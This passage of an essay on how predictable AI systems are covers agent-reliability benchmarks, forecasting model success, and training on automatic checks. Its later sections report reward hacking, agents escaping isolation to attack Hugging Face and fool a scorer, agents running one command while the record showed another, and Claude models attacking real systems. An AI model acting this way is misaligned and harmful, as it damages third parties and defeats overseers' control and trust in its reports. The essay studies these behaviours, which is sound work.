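A complete list of possibilities can also contain results that nobody has come close to finding. FunSearch's 512-point cap set is one of 2⁶⁵⁶¹ possible collections of points in dimension 8, and mathematicians could have described all of those collections long before the program found this one. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses FunSearch and AlphaEvolve to argue against the idea that AI can only reproduce an average of what people have written. On 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The novelty came from combining a model with a search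 and an automatic check, not from the model alone.

A reliable system that follows rules doesn't have to repeat itself. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) notes that mere rule-following seems uncreative because people expect it to produce the same things again and again. But a system can follow an algorithm and also draw on enough randomness to keep producing new and valuable outputs in a controlled way. The expectation of repetition, which is one of the intuitions behind inferring predictability from rules, therefore holds for only some rules.

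A list of a system's possible outputs is still useful. A beginner can be sure that a chess program won't upset the board because it can only output moves. The possible outputs of an AI agent that can use a computer are also easy to list, as strings of characters that it might type. But a command's effects depend on the machine that receives it, and agents have gained access to computers that their testers never meant them to reach. To rule out such effects, people have to know what the agent's commands can reach, which a list of the commands doesn't include.

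## How predictable are current AI systems when measured?

One way to measure an agent's predictability is to give it the same task several times and compare the runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues did this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to simulated customers and can change their bookings or issue refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model supported that setting.

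They use "reliability" to mean much more than accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct. They borrowed the broader idea from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can be disastrous, and divided it into twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether repeated runs match. Robustness is whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, rearranged data and broken tools. Predictability, in their narrow sense, is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does. Their overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

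### Five runs of the same task

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time, right or wrong. If it succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that solves a task in 8 of 10 runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and so does one that solves it in 2 of 10. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0.

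The 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scored between 0.55 and 0.87 for consistency across repeated runs of the same task. With five runs per task, a score of 0.87 means that two runs of the same task ended differently about 8% of the time, and 0.55 means about 28%. The agent with the lowest score got 50.3% of its tasks right. The least accurate agent got 16.7% right but scored 0.80, higher than ten of the others, because it failed so regularly. Someone who had watched it could forecast most of its results.

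Two further measures compare the paths that agents took, using only the successful runs. One looks at the mix of actions, such as what share were searches and what share were calculations. For two runs with shares P and Q, the difference between the mixes is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where M is the average of P and Q and each sum runs over the types of action. It is 0 if the mixes are the same and 1 if the runs have no type of action in common. The agent's score is 1 minus the average divergence. The other measure looks at the order of the actions. It counts how many actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run into the other, and the score is

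1 − (number of changes) / (number of actions in the longer run)

averaged over pairs of runs. Suppose an agent searches, reads, calculates and answers in one run, and searches, calculates, reads and answers in the next. The mixes are identical, so it scores 1 for mix. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements out of four actions, so it scores 0.5 for order.

The agents scored between 0.77 and 0.90 for mix and between 0.58 and 0.78 for order, and each scored higher on mix. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when". Someone who has seen an agent succeed at a task can guess well which tools it will use next time, but less well in what order. Even the guess about tools is coarse, because two searches count as the same type of action whatever the agent searched for.

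The testers didn't foresee some of the paths the agents took. When they reviewed their GAIA experiments, they found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted the answers. They blocked such sites, closed two other leaks and reported new results.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can vary more.

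The published scores also fit a milder conclusion, that accuracy and reliability tend to rise together. The six agents with accuracy above 65% all have overall reliability scores of 0.84 or more, and the other nine have 0.80 or less. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but the scales are different, so the narrower range doesn't prove that reliability is lagging. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on the same tasks every time, which lets people avoid those tasks, while the other fails on different tasks in each run.

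### Can an agent tell when it is wrong?

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. One of their two tests of these ratings was calibration, which compares confidence with results. A well-calibrated agent is right on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. The score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and it ranged from 0.36, a gap of 64 percentage points, to 0.93, a gap of 7. Recent models, especially Claude models, were noticeably better calibrated than older ones, but even the newest were overconfident on τ-bench.

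Discrimination is the chance that a task the agent got right has a higher confidence rating than one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that is right 80% of the time and rates every answer at 80 is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The agents' discrimination scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, was one of the two that scored 0.54. On GAIA, discrimination has hardly improved over time, and it fell in some of the newest models. On τ-bench it has generally improved, but for most models, throwing out the least confident answers still raised accuracy no more than throwing out answers at random. That result comes from only 26 tasks and could easily change on a larger set.

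Ratings that are far from perfect can still be very useful. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 1,000 questions and rates 700 answers at 93 and the other 300 at 50. About 49 of the confident answers and 150 of the doubtful ones will be wrong, so a person who checks only the doubtful 300 will find three-quarters of the mistakes. This model's discrimination score would be 0.78, slightly higher than the best score among the 15 agents. However, the agents gave their ratings after finishing, so the ratings can help someone decide whether to check an answer but not whether to hand over the task.

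### A second model that forecasts the first

Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have proposed a field of research called Predictable AI. Their paper *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as how far people can anticipate certain measurable outcomes, such as whether a system will succeed and whether it will be safe. The definition deliberately leaves out most prediction of a system's outputs and the steps it takes to reach them, because anticipating every step is impractical and people often want outputs they could not have produced themselves. For example, a company that asks a model for a marketing speech may want surprising wording but still want to know beforehand that the speech won't offend anyone.

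The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average success rate of 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is. Two more cars' failures depend on both, and the last two cars' failures follow no simple pattern. Passengers who know the first car's pattern can look at a map and decide whether to get in. For the last two cars, they may have only the average to rely on.

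The car is the "base" system in this scheme, and whatever forecasts its success is the "alt" system. The forecaster for the first car could be a formula with one variable, the windingness of the road, and its user need not know anything about how the car drives. Predictability in this sense depends on the forecaster as well as the system. If someone finds a pattern in the sixth car's failures, that car becomes more predictable even though it hasn't changed.

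Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built forecasters of this kind for 15 language models. They started from the premise that an average score helps very little in predicting single cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but a forecast based only on that average would give it a 79.8% chance on both the easiest question and the hardest.

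Their method goes like this:

1. A language model rates each of 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks, on 18 scales. Most scales measure how much the question demands of some ability or area of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or social science, from 0 to 5 or more.
2. The model under study answers the questions. Its ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.
3. A simple program learns from these results how the ratings, together with one for how easily someone could guess the answer, relate to the model's success.
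4. For a new question, the program takes the ratings and gives the probability that the model will answer correctly.

In the paper's example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. One can predict both that the model will fail and why, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4.

The researchers measured the forecasts with the same kind of discrimination score, on which guessing scores 0.5. The forecasters averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks they had never seen and 0.75 on entire benchmarks they had never seen. Someone who knew only a model's average accuracy would score 0.5, because they would have to give every question the same chance. The forecasters' probabilities were well calibrated, with average gaps of about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, in the same order.

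*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports roughly 88% accuracy on new tasks. In the 2025 paper, however, 0.88 is the discrimination score for forecasts of GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks. The score for new tasks was 0.85, and neither figure is a percentage of correct forecasts.

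These forecasts are good, but they predict only outcomes, and the strongest model in the 2025 paper was OpenAI's o1. On new benchmarks, the forecasters' scores fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that reason at length before answering and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to gaps in the forecasters' training data, including a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. If they are right, forecasting may get harder as models improve, because forecasters need examples of a model's failures to learn where it fails.

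### What people expect models to get right

Most users have no forecasting program and rely on their own sense of what a model can do. In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that this sense was a poor guide. They tested several families of language models on tasks such as addition and anagrams, and asked people how hard the tasks were. The larger models got more right, but they still made mistakes on tasks that people considered easy, so people could not safely stop checking at any level of difficulty. The larger models were also more likely to give a wrong answer where smaller ones had avoided answering. Those models are now several generations old, and current ones get far more of these tasks right.

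The later work on general scales suggests why a task that looks easy may not be. Two of the 18 scales measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, neither of which has to do with depth of thought. Ten simple sums require no more mathematical ability than one, but a model that gets each sum right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will get all ten right only 82% of the time. The model may also have been trained on common questions and do worse on unfamiliar versions that seem just as easy to a person.

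Rewording a request without changing its meaning can also lower an agent's accuracy. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, the 15 agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. Most handled broken tools better than reworded instructions. The newest models were generally slightly less sensitive to wording.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people form these expectations, using data on how seeing the answer to one question changed their beliefs about how a model would do on another. These changes followed regular patterns, so the researchers could predict them. But the models' abilities didn't follow the same patterns, so when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the tasks people chose to give it.

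Suppose, for example, that people hand over a task only if they are nearly certain the model will get it right. They trust a weak model with ten simple tasks, and it gets them all right. Then they see a stronger model solve a hard physics problem, conclude that it can do anything easier, and trust it with a hundred tasks. It gets 90 right, including the original ten. The stronger model is at least as good at every task, but people now get ten wrong answers they didn't expect. The study measured what people as a group inferred from a single question, so people who have worked with one model for months may be better at predicting its mistakes.

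### Are the mistakes systematic or scattered?

Someone who can't predict whether a model will fail on a question might still predict how, if they have seen it fail before and it always makes the same mistake. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat the same mistake. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally collecting at least 30 answers to each question or task.

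They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

For example, suppose a model writes a program several times, and 80% of its attempts pass a certain test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.8. That is 0.2 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The two add up to 0.2, which is the failure rate. The incoherence is 0.16/0.2, or 80%. A model that fails the test every time has an incoherence of 0.

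In every setting the researchers tried, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Task difficulty could explain this, since models reason longer on hard questions, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the answers with more reasoning varied much more. This is good evidence that length matters apart from difficulty, although a model may also reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

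When models answered the safety questions in their own words, their outputs became hard to predict. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time. The questions had no single correct answer to measure bias against, so the researchers measured only how much the replies varied in meaning. This variation also increased with the length of the reasoning.

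Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion weights, larger models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. Their remaining mistakes were more systematic than those of smaller models on easy questions but more scattered on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy.

Greater incoherence can be a sign of progress. In the program example, the incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate. If a model used to fail a hard test every time and now passes it half the time, its incoherence on that test has risen from 0 to 50%, so it has become more useful but harder to predict. This objection largely doesn't apply to the comparison of longer and shorter answers, because accuracy hardly differed between the groups.

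Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long, complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they think the training goals behind the tasks they studied were sound. They expect systematic error to dominate as a model becomes more capable if its developers train it towards the wrong goal.

Scattered mistakes are easier to reduce than repeated ones. The researchers had o4-mini answer each of a set of difficult science questions 320 times, then averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E but didn't change the bias. For example, averaging sixteen answers would reduce a variance of 0.16 to about 0.01 but leave a squared bias of 0.04 unchanged. Repetition also helps people notice scattered mistakes, because the answers disagree, whereas a model that repeats the same mistake looks confident and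 consistent. Averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

### Predictable totals, unpredictable cases

The strongest evidence that language models are predictable concerns their average performance. As Hägele and colleagues note, a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, broadly follows a power law,

loss ∝ N^(−α)

where N is the number of weights. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated α at about 0.076, which means that a model with ten times as many weights has a loss about 16% lower. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and computing power. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. Developers can therefore forecast something about a model before it exists, which is more than anyone can do for a particular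 answer.

Some methods also forecast benchmark scores. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of their study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe how Ruan and colleagues predict a new model's total score from the computing power used to train it, if they have already studied its family and the benchmark. This method doesn't predict which questions the model will get wrong.

A total can be predictable when single cases are not because independent mistakes tend to even out. Suppose a model has a probability p of success on each of n tasks, and its results are independent. The standard deviation of the share it gets right, a measure of how far that share typically strays from p, is

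√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 10,000, the standard deviation of the share correct is 0.4 percentage points. The model will almost certainly get between 79% and 81% of the tasks right, although the best forecast for any one task is still an 80% chance of success. Insurers use the same arithmetic to estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

The arithmetic is less reassuring if the mistakes are connected, and copies of the same model share the same weaknesses. If the correlation between the results of any two tasks is ρ, the standard deviation becomes

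√(p(1 − p)(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ))

A correlation of only 0.01 between task outcomes raises the typical error in a forecast of the overall success rate from 0.4 percentage points to 4, and adding more tasks hardly reduces it. The forecast also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same. A car that has trouble in fog may succeed on 62.5% of its trips over a year but on far fewer in a foggy November.

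How much people need to know about individual cases depends on how they use the results. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. A programmer who reads each suggestion before using it can still use such an agent. An airline that lets it issue refunds unsupervised could predict the number of mistakes quite accurately but would not know which customers had received the wrong amount.

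## What does training a model to pass checks do to its behaviour?

An airline that wants fewer wrong refunds could train its agent on an automatic check, such as whether each refund matches the fare rules. Developers now routinely train models this way to do mathematics, write programs and work as agents. The method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, goes like this:

1. The model attempts a task several times. Its attempts differ because it draws tokens at random.
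2. A program checks each attempt. In mathematics it usually compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs tests.
3. An attempt that passes gets a reward of 1, and one that fails gets 0.
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

It repeats this with thousands of tasks. In a common version called GRPO, the size of the adjustment depends on how the other attempts at the same task did. Attempt i gets an "advantage" of

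A(i) = (r(i) − mean) / standard deviation

where r(i) is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the training gives no direct credit to particular steps. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s. It gets 1/4, which is correct. Because the check tests the answer without supplying a method, the training makes crossing out digits more likely.

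### Tasks that nobody can write rules for

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that this kind of training had changed which tasks computers can take over. In the text that MarketNews reposted, he contrasts hand-written programs with neural networks, which people produce by setting an objective and searching for weights that meet it. Hand-written programs automate what people can specify, so in the 1980s the best candidates for automation were jobs with a fixed procedure, such as bookkeeping. Now, he argues, the best candidates are tasks whose results a machine can check: "If a task/job is verifiable, then it is optimizable" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He says the model must be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward.

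Jason Wei, another AI researcher, proposed a similar "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Under this law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a machine can check a solution in seconds, it can check many at once, the check closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

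Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. But Wei also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so the evidence includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so an unsolved task need not count as a counterexample. For example, factoring the product of two 300-digit primes has the first four properties, but practice has not yet made any model good at it.

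Even as a rough tendency, the law is awkward for the inference from reliability to rules. In 1980, if a machine did a job reliably, somebody had almost certainly written down how to do it. Karpathy and Wei describe a way to get the same reliability when nobody can write that down, and it works best on the tasks whose results are easiest to check. A good record on checkable tasks is therefore weaker evidence of a rule that a person could state than it was when people wrote all the programs. (Adding long numbers is one of Wei's examples of a task without this asymmetry, since checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them.)

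### Does the training make models more uniform?

Training might make behaviour easier to predict even if it doesn't produce rules. Suppose that in a hundred attempts at a problem, a model uses one correct method 60 times, uses another correct method 30 times, and fails 10 times. Every correct attempt earns the same reward, but the first method earns it twice as often, so the training strengthens it about twice as much. The model then uses that method more often in the next round. If the shares end up at 95%, 4% and 1%, the uncertainty about what the model will do has fallen from 1.3 bits to 0.3.

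*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes a feedback loop in which a model that varies less finds fewer new ways to succeed, so training narrows its behaviour further. If nothing interrupts the loop, it ends in "collapse", where the model is confident and has stopped learning.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this. They tracked the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next token. According to Ericsson (2025), in a summary also titled *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, they trained eleven open models from four families. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. The two were related by

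R = −a·e^H + b

where R is the model's score on test problems, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. With invented values of a = 10 and b = 60, a model with an entropy of 0.6 would score about 42%, and one with no entropy left would score 50%. It could never do better than that, because it would have no variety left to trade for a higher score.

Cui and colleagues fitted the constants to the first 36 training steps and predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1%. This is the best evidence that success on checkable tasks goes with predictability. As models got more answers right, their choices became less random, and researchers could forecast how much the models would improve.

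Later experiments showed that models can improve without becoming so uniform. Cui and colleagues found that a few tokens caused most of the fall in entropy, and they limited how much training could adjust those tokens. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page of instructions for their method, one version kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary training did and raised a 32-billion-weight model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that developers can control entropy just by changing the limits on how far each update may move a token's probability.

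In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) held a model's entropy near its original level and found that its score on a mathematics competition kept rising, eventually passing that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. They also found that ordinary training made the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers, and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. A model can therefore become more uniform while its confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right.

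In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026), Yu, Li and Wu compared six versions of the training on two models and found that entropy did not reliably predict which version would score best. One version drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet the larger model trained with it still scored 71.0% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 77.2% for the best version. Another run, which used one of Cui and colleagues' own methods, broke down in a way that a curve fitted to the early steps would not have predicted. Its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as the model began to write until it ran out of space and stopped giving final answers in the required form.

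Low entropy mainly helps people predict a model's answer if they have already seen it answer the same prompt, because the model will probably make the same choices again. Small uncertainties also add up over a long answer. An average of 0.05 bits per token comes to 100 bits over 2,000 tokens, the same as for the sorting program with a hundred free choices.

### What happens over many attempts

Another way to measure variety is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose an untrained model solves one problem half the time and a second one 5% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 95% of the time and the second never. On a single attempt, the trained model does better, averaging 47.5% against 27.5%. Over a hundred attempts, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained one will solve only the first.

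Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models they started from on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one or a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also gave reasonably high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but did not teach them new ways to reason.

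If that is right, someone who studied the untrained model closely could list the methods its trained version was likely to use. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) supports this. It sorted an untrained model's solutions into a small set of strategies, which the model would use again when told to in plain language. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the problems a model can no longer solve after training are mostly ones it had solved only occasionally before. A correct solution that turns up once in a few hundred attempts may never appear in the small groups of attempts used for training, so training doesn't reinforce it.

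Other results show models solving problems after training that they could not solve before. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 study which argued that longer training lets models solve some problems that were previously beyond them. The clearest recent case is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved 33 problems after reinforcement learning that it had not solved before, and failed on one that it had. The trained model also solved more problems with eight attempts than the earlier version did with 256.

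*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training the same models. Ordinary training lowered the share of mathematics problems they solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. The share rose by 9.8 points when the models were first shown a few of a stronger model's solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, then trained on problems of suitable difficulty. Some of the new solution methods came from the stronger model, so this doesn't show that rewards alone produced them.

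A solution can be missing from 256 attempts by the untrained model and still not be new. If that model would produce it once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256. Training may therefore have made a very rare solution common instead of creating a new one. This distinction matters for theories of learning but much less for prediction, because anyone who had read all 256 attempts would still have been surprised by the solution.

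The evidence therefore only partly supports the observer's argument. Training on checks usually makes a model vary less when it repeats a task, and in Yu and colleagues' experiments every trained model they could assess used a somewhat narrower range of correct methods. This helps people who have already watched the model work on similar problems. But the amount of narrowing depends on the training settings and can't be inferred from the score. The training also narrows behaviour towards whatever the check rewards, which may not be what its designers intended.

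### Passing the check the wrong way

Reward hacking means satisfying a check without doing what its designers intended. OpenAI reports that, in one of its training runs, a model had to recreate software that it could test but not read. The model found a way to reach the original and submitted a copy. The copy matched perfectly, so the model got its reward, which made it more likely to do something similar again.

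An observer with a list of passes would count this as a success like any other. Step 4 of the argument is that the process applies the standard its outputs meet. Here, that would be true only of the checking program's standard. People wanted new software that behaved like the old, but the program tested only whether the two behaved alike, not whether the software was new.

How often this happens depends heavily on the task. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had hacked 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks and 30.4% on another, where the model could see how the scoring worked. According to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), METR found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs in early 2026 on tasks that required eight hours or more. These rates don't show a trend, because the tasks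 differ and the last figure leaves out failed runs. Fortune (2026) reported that by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to cheat so often that METR could not confidently assess its abilities.

A developer can predict from such figures that a model will sometimes cheat, and perhaps how often. Predicting how it will cheat is harder, because developers normally close the loopholes they know about, so the ones that remain are disproportionately those that nobody thought of. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed.

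### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit known weaknesses in software. The test used tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others and from the internet. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days.

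METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. OpenAI found that the 198 tasks no model had ever solved were 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

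METR found that the agents apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's report emphasizes their search for solutions online. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answer in the intended way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

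METR's account is limited because the researchers had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read much of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and a small part of the activity was missing. The conditions were also unusual, since most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, running without the safeguards that customers' models have. In a later test, OpenAI found that its ordinary product instructions and software could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack the systems around it.

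OpenAI had known about reward hacking for a decade, and it also had more specific warnings. In May, agents in training had begun leaving one another messages. In late June, a security alert led staff to discover agents using the same kind of message board during an earlier run of the test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI could therefore have foreseen that agents given impossible tasks would look for a way around them, and that some would communicate with one another.

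Hardly anyone foresaw what the agents did next. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports having got five things wrong even after OpenAI announced the attack, including the number of agents, how much they communicated and the motive. Cotra also had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the others. Someone who knew that each agent had been trained to pass its own check, and so predicted that it would do whatever helped it pass, would have got this wrong too.

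Training partly explains this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the runs that produced the research model and found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication all increased as training went on. The model was sometimes rewarded for these behaviours. OpenAI thinks agents began to communicate without permission because it had trained them to cooperate through an official channel, where cooperation was useful. Training rewarded results that passed the check, and the habits that produced those results carried over to a situation that nobody had planned.

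### Claude's attacks on real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations during security exercises. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Each agent was working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger evidence that they were real, the model wrote more often that it might do real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

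Another model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic restarted the model from different points in the same episode, it usually kept attacking. The original run alone would therefore have been a misleading guide to what the model would do next time.

Anthropic identified two problems. Claude tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue the task, and it was willing to do harm to finish it. Anthropic had seen milder versions of both, but its tests before release had not shown that they could be this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. At first, in July, it had wrongly described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had said it believed it was in a simulation.

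Once Anthropic knew what to test for, it measured the behaviour in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Such incidents seem to be very rare, since a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, most of them from other kinds of work, found no others as serious as these four. A prediction that a given run would cause no such harm would almost certainly have been right, but it would not have helped anyone find the exceptions.

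These incidents are weaker evidence than OpenAI's about the effects of training on checks. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some of its reinforcement learning runs, but the bias did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause. It found that more training aimed at good conduct reduced the problem.

### Rewarding the steps

Developers can also reward a model for its steps, alongside or instead of its result. Researchers call this "process supervision", as opposed to "outcome supervision", which rewards only the result. A person or another model reads the working and marks each step, so a model that crosses out the 6s in 16/64 gets no credit for that step.

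Even in mathematics, a model can pass the check without reasoning validly. Yue and colleagues read their trained model's correct solutions to the hardest competition problems it had solved. For four of the six problems, at least one correct answer was backed by valid reasoning. For the other two, none had reasoning they could accept. Yu and colleagues also treat passing the check and reasoning validly as separate properties. They cite a 2022 study of school mathematics problems by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, which found that supervising final answers and supervising steps produced similar numbers of correct final answers. Getting the steps right, however, required either feedback on the steps or a learned substitute for it.

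Outcome supervision makes outcomes more predictable but doesn't specify how the model should reach them. Process supervision can also make the steps more predictable, because the model learns to take the kinds of steps people have approved. But somebody has to know which steps are good, which brings back some of the work of writing rules that Karpathy and Wei hoped to avoid. Process supervision also discourages good methods that the markers don't recognize. If AlphaGo's developers had rewarded only moves that professionals approved of, its play would have been easier to predict, but it would probably never have played move 37.

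A model can learn to pass a check on its steps without doing what the check was meant to ensure. The steps it writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer, so rewarding good written steps may improve only what it writes, not how it reaches its answers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected the scorer to examine their steps, so many of them looked for ways to falsify the record. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, METR found an agent running one command while the record showed another, though all the cases it saw were small tests.

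## Does reliability on checkable tasks extend to tasks nobody can check?

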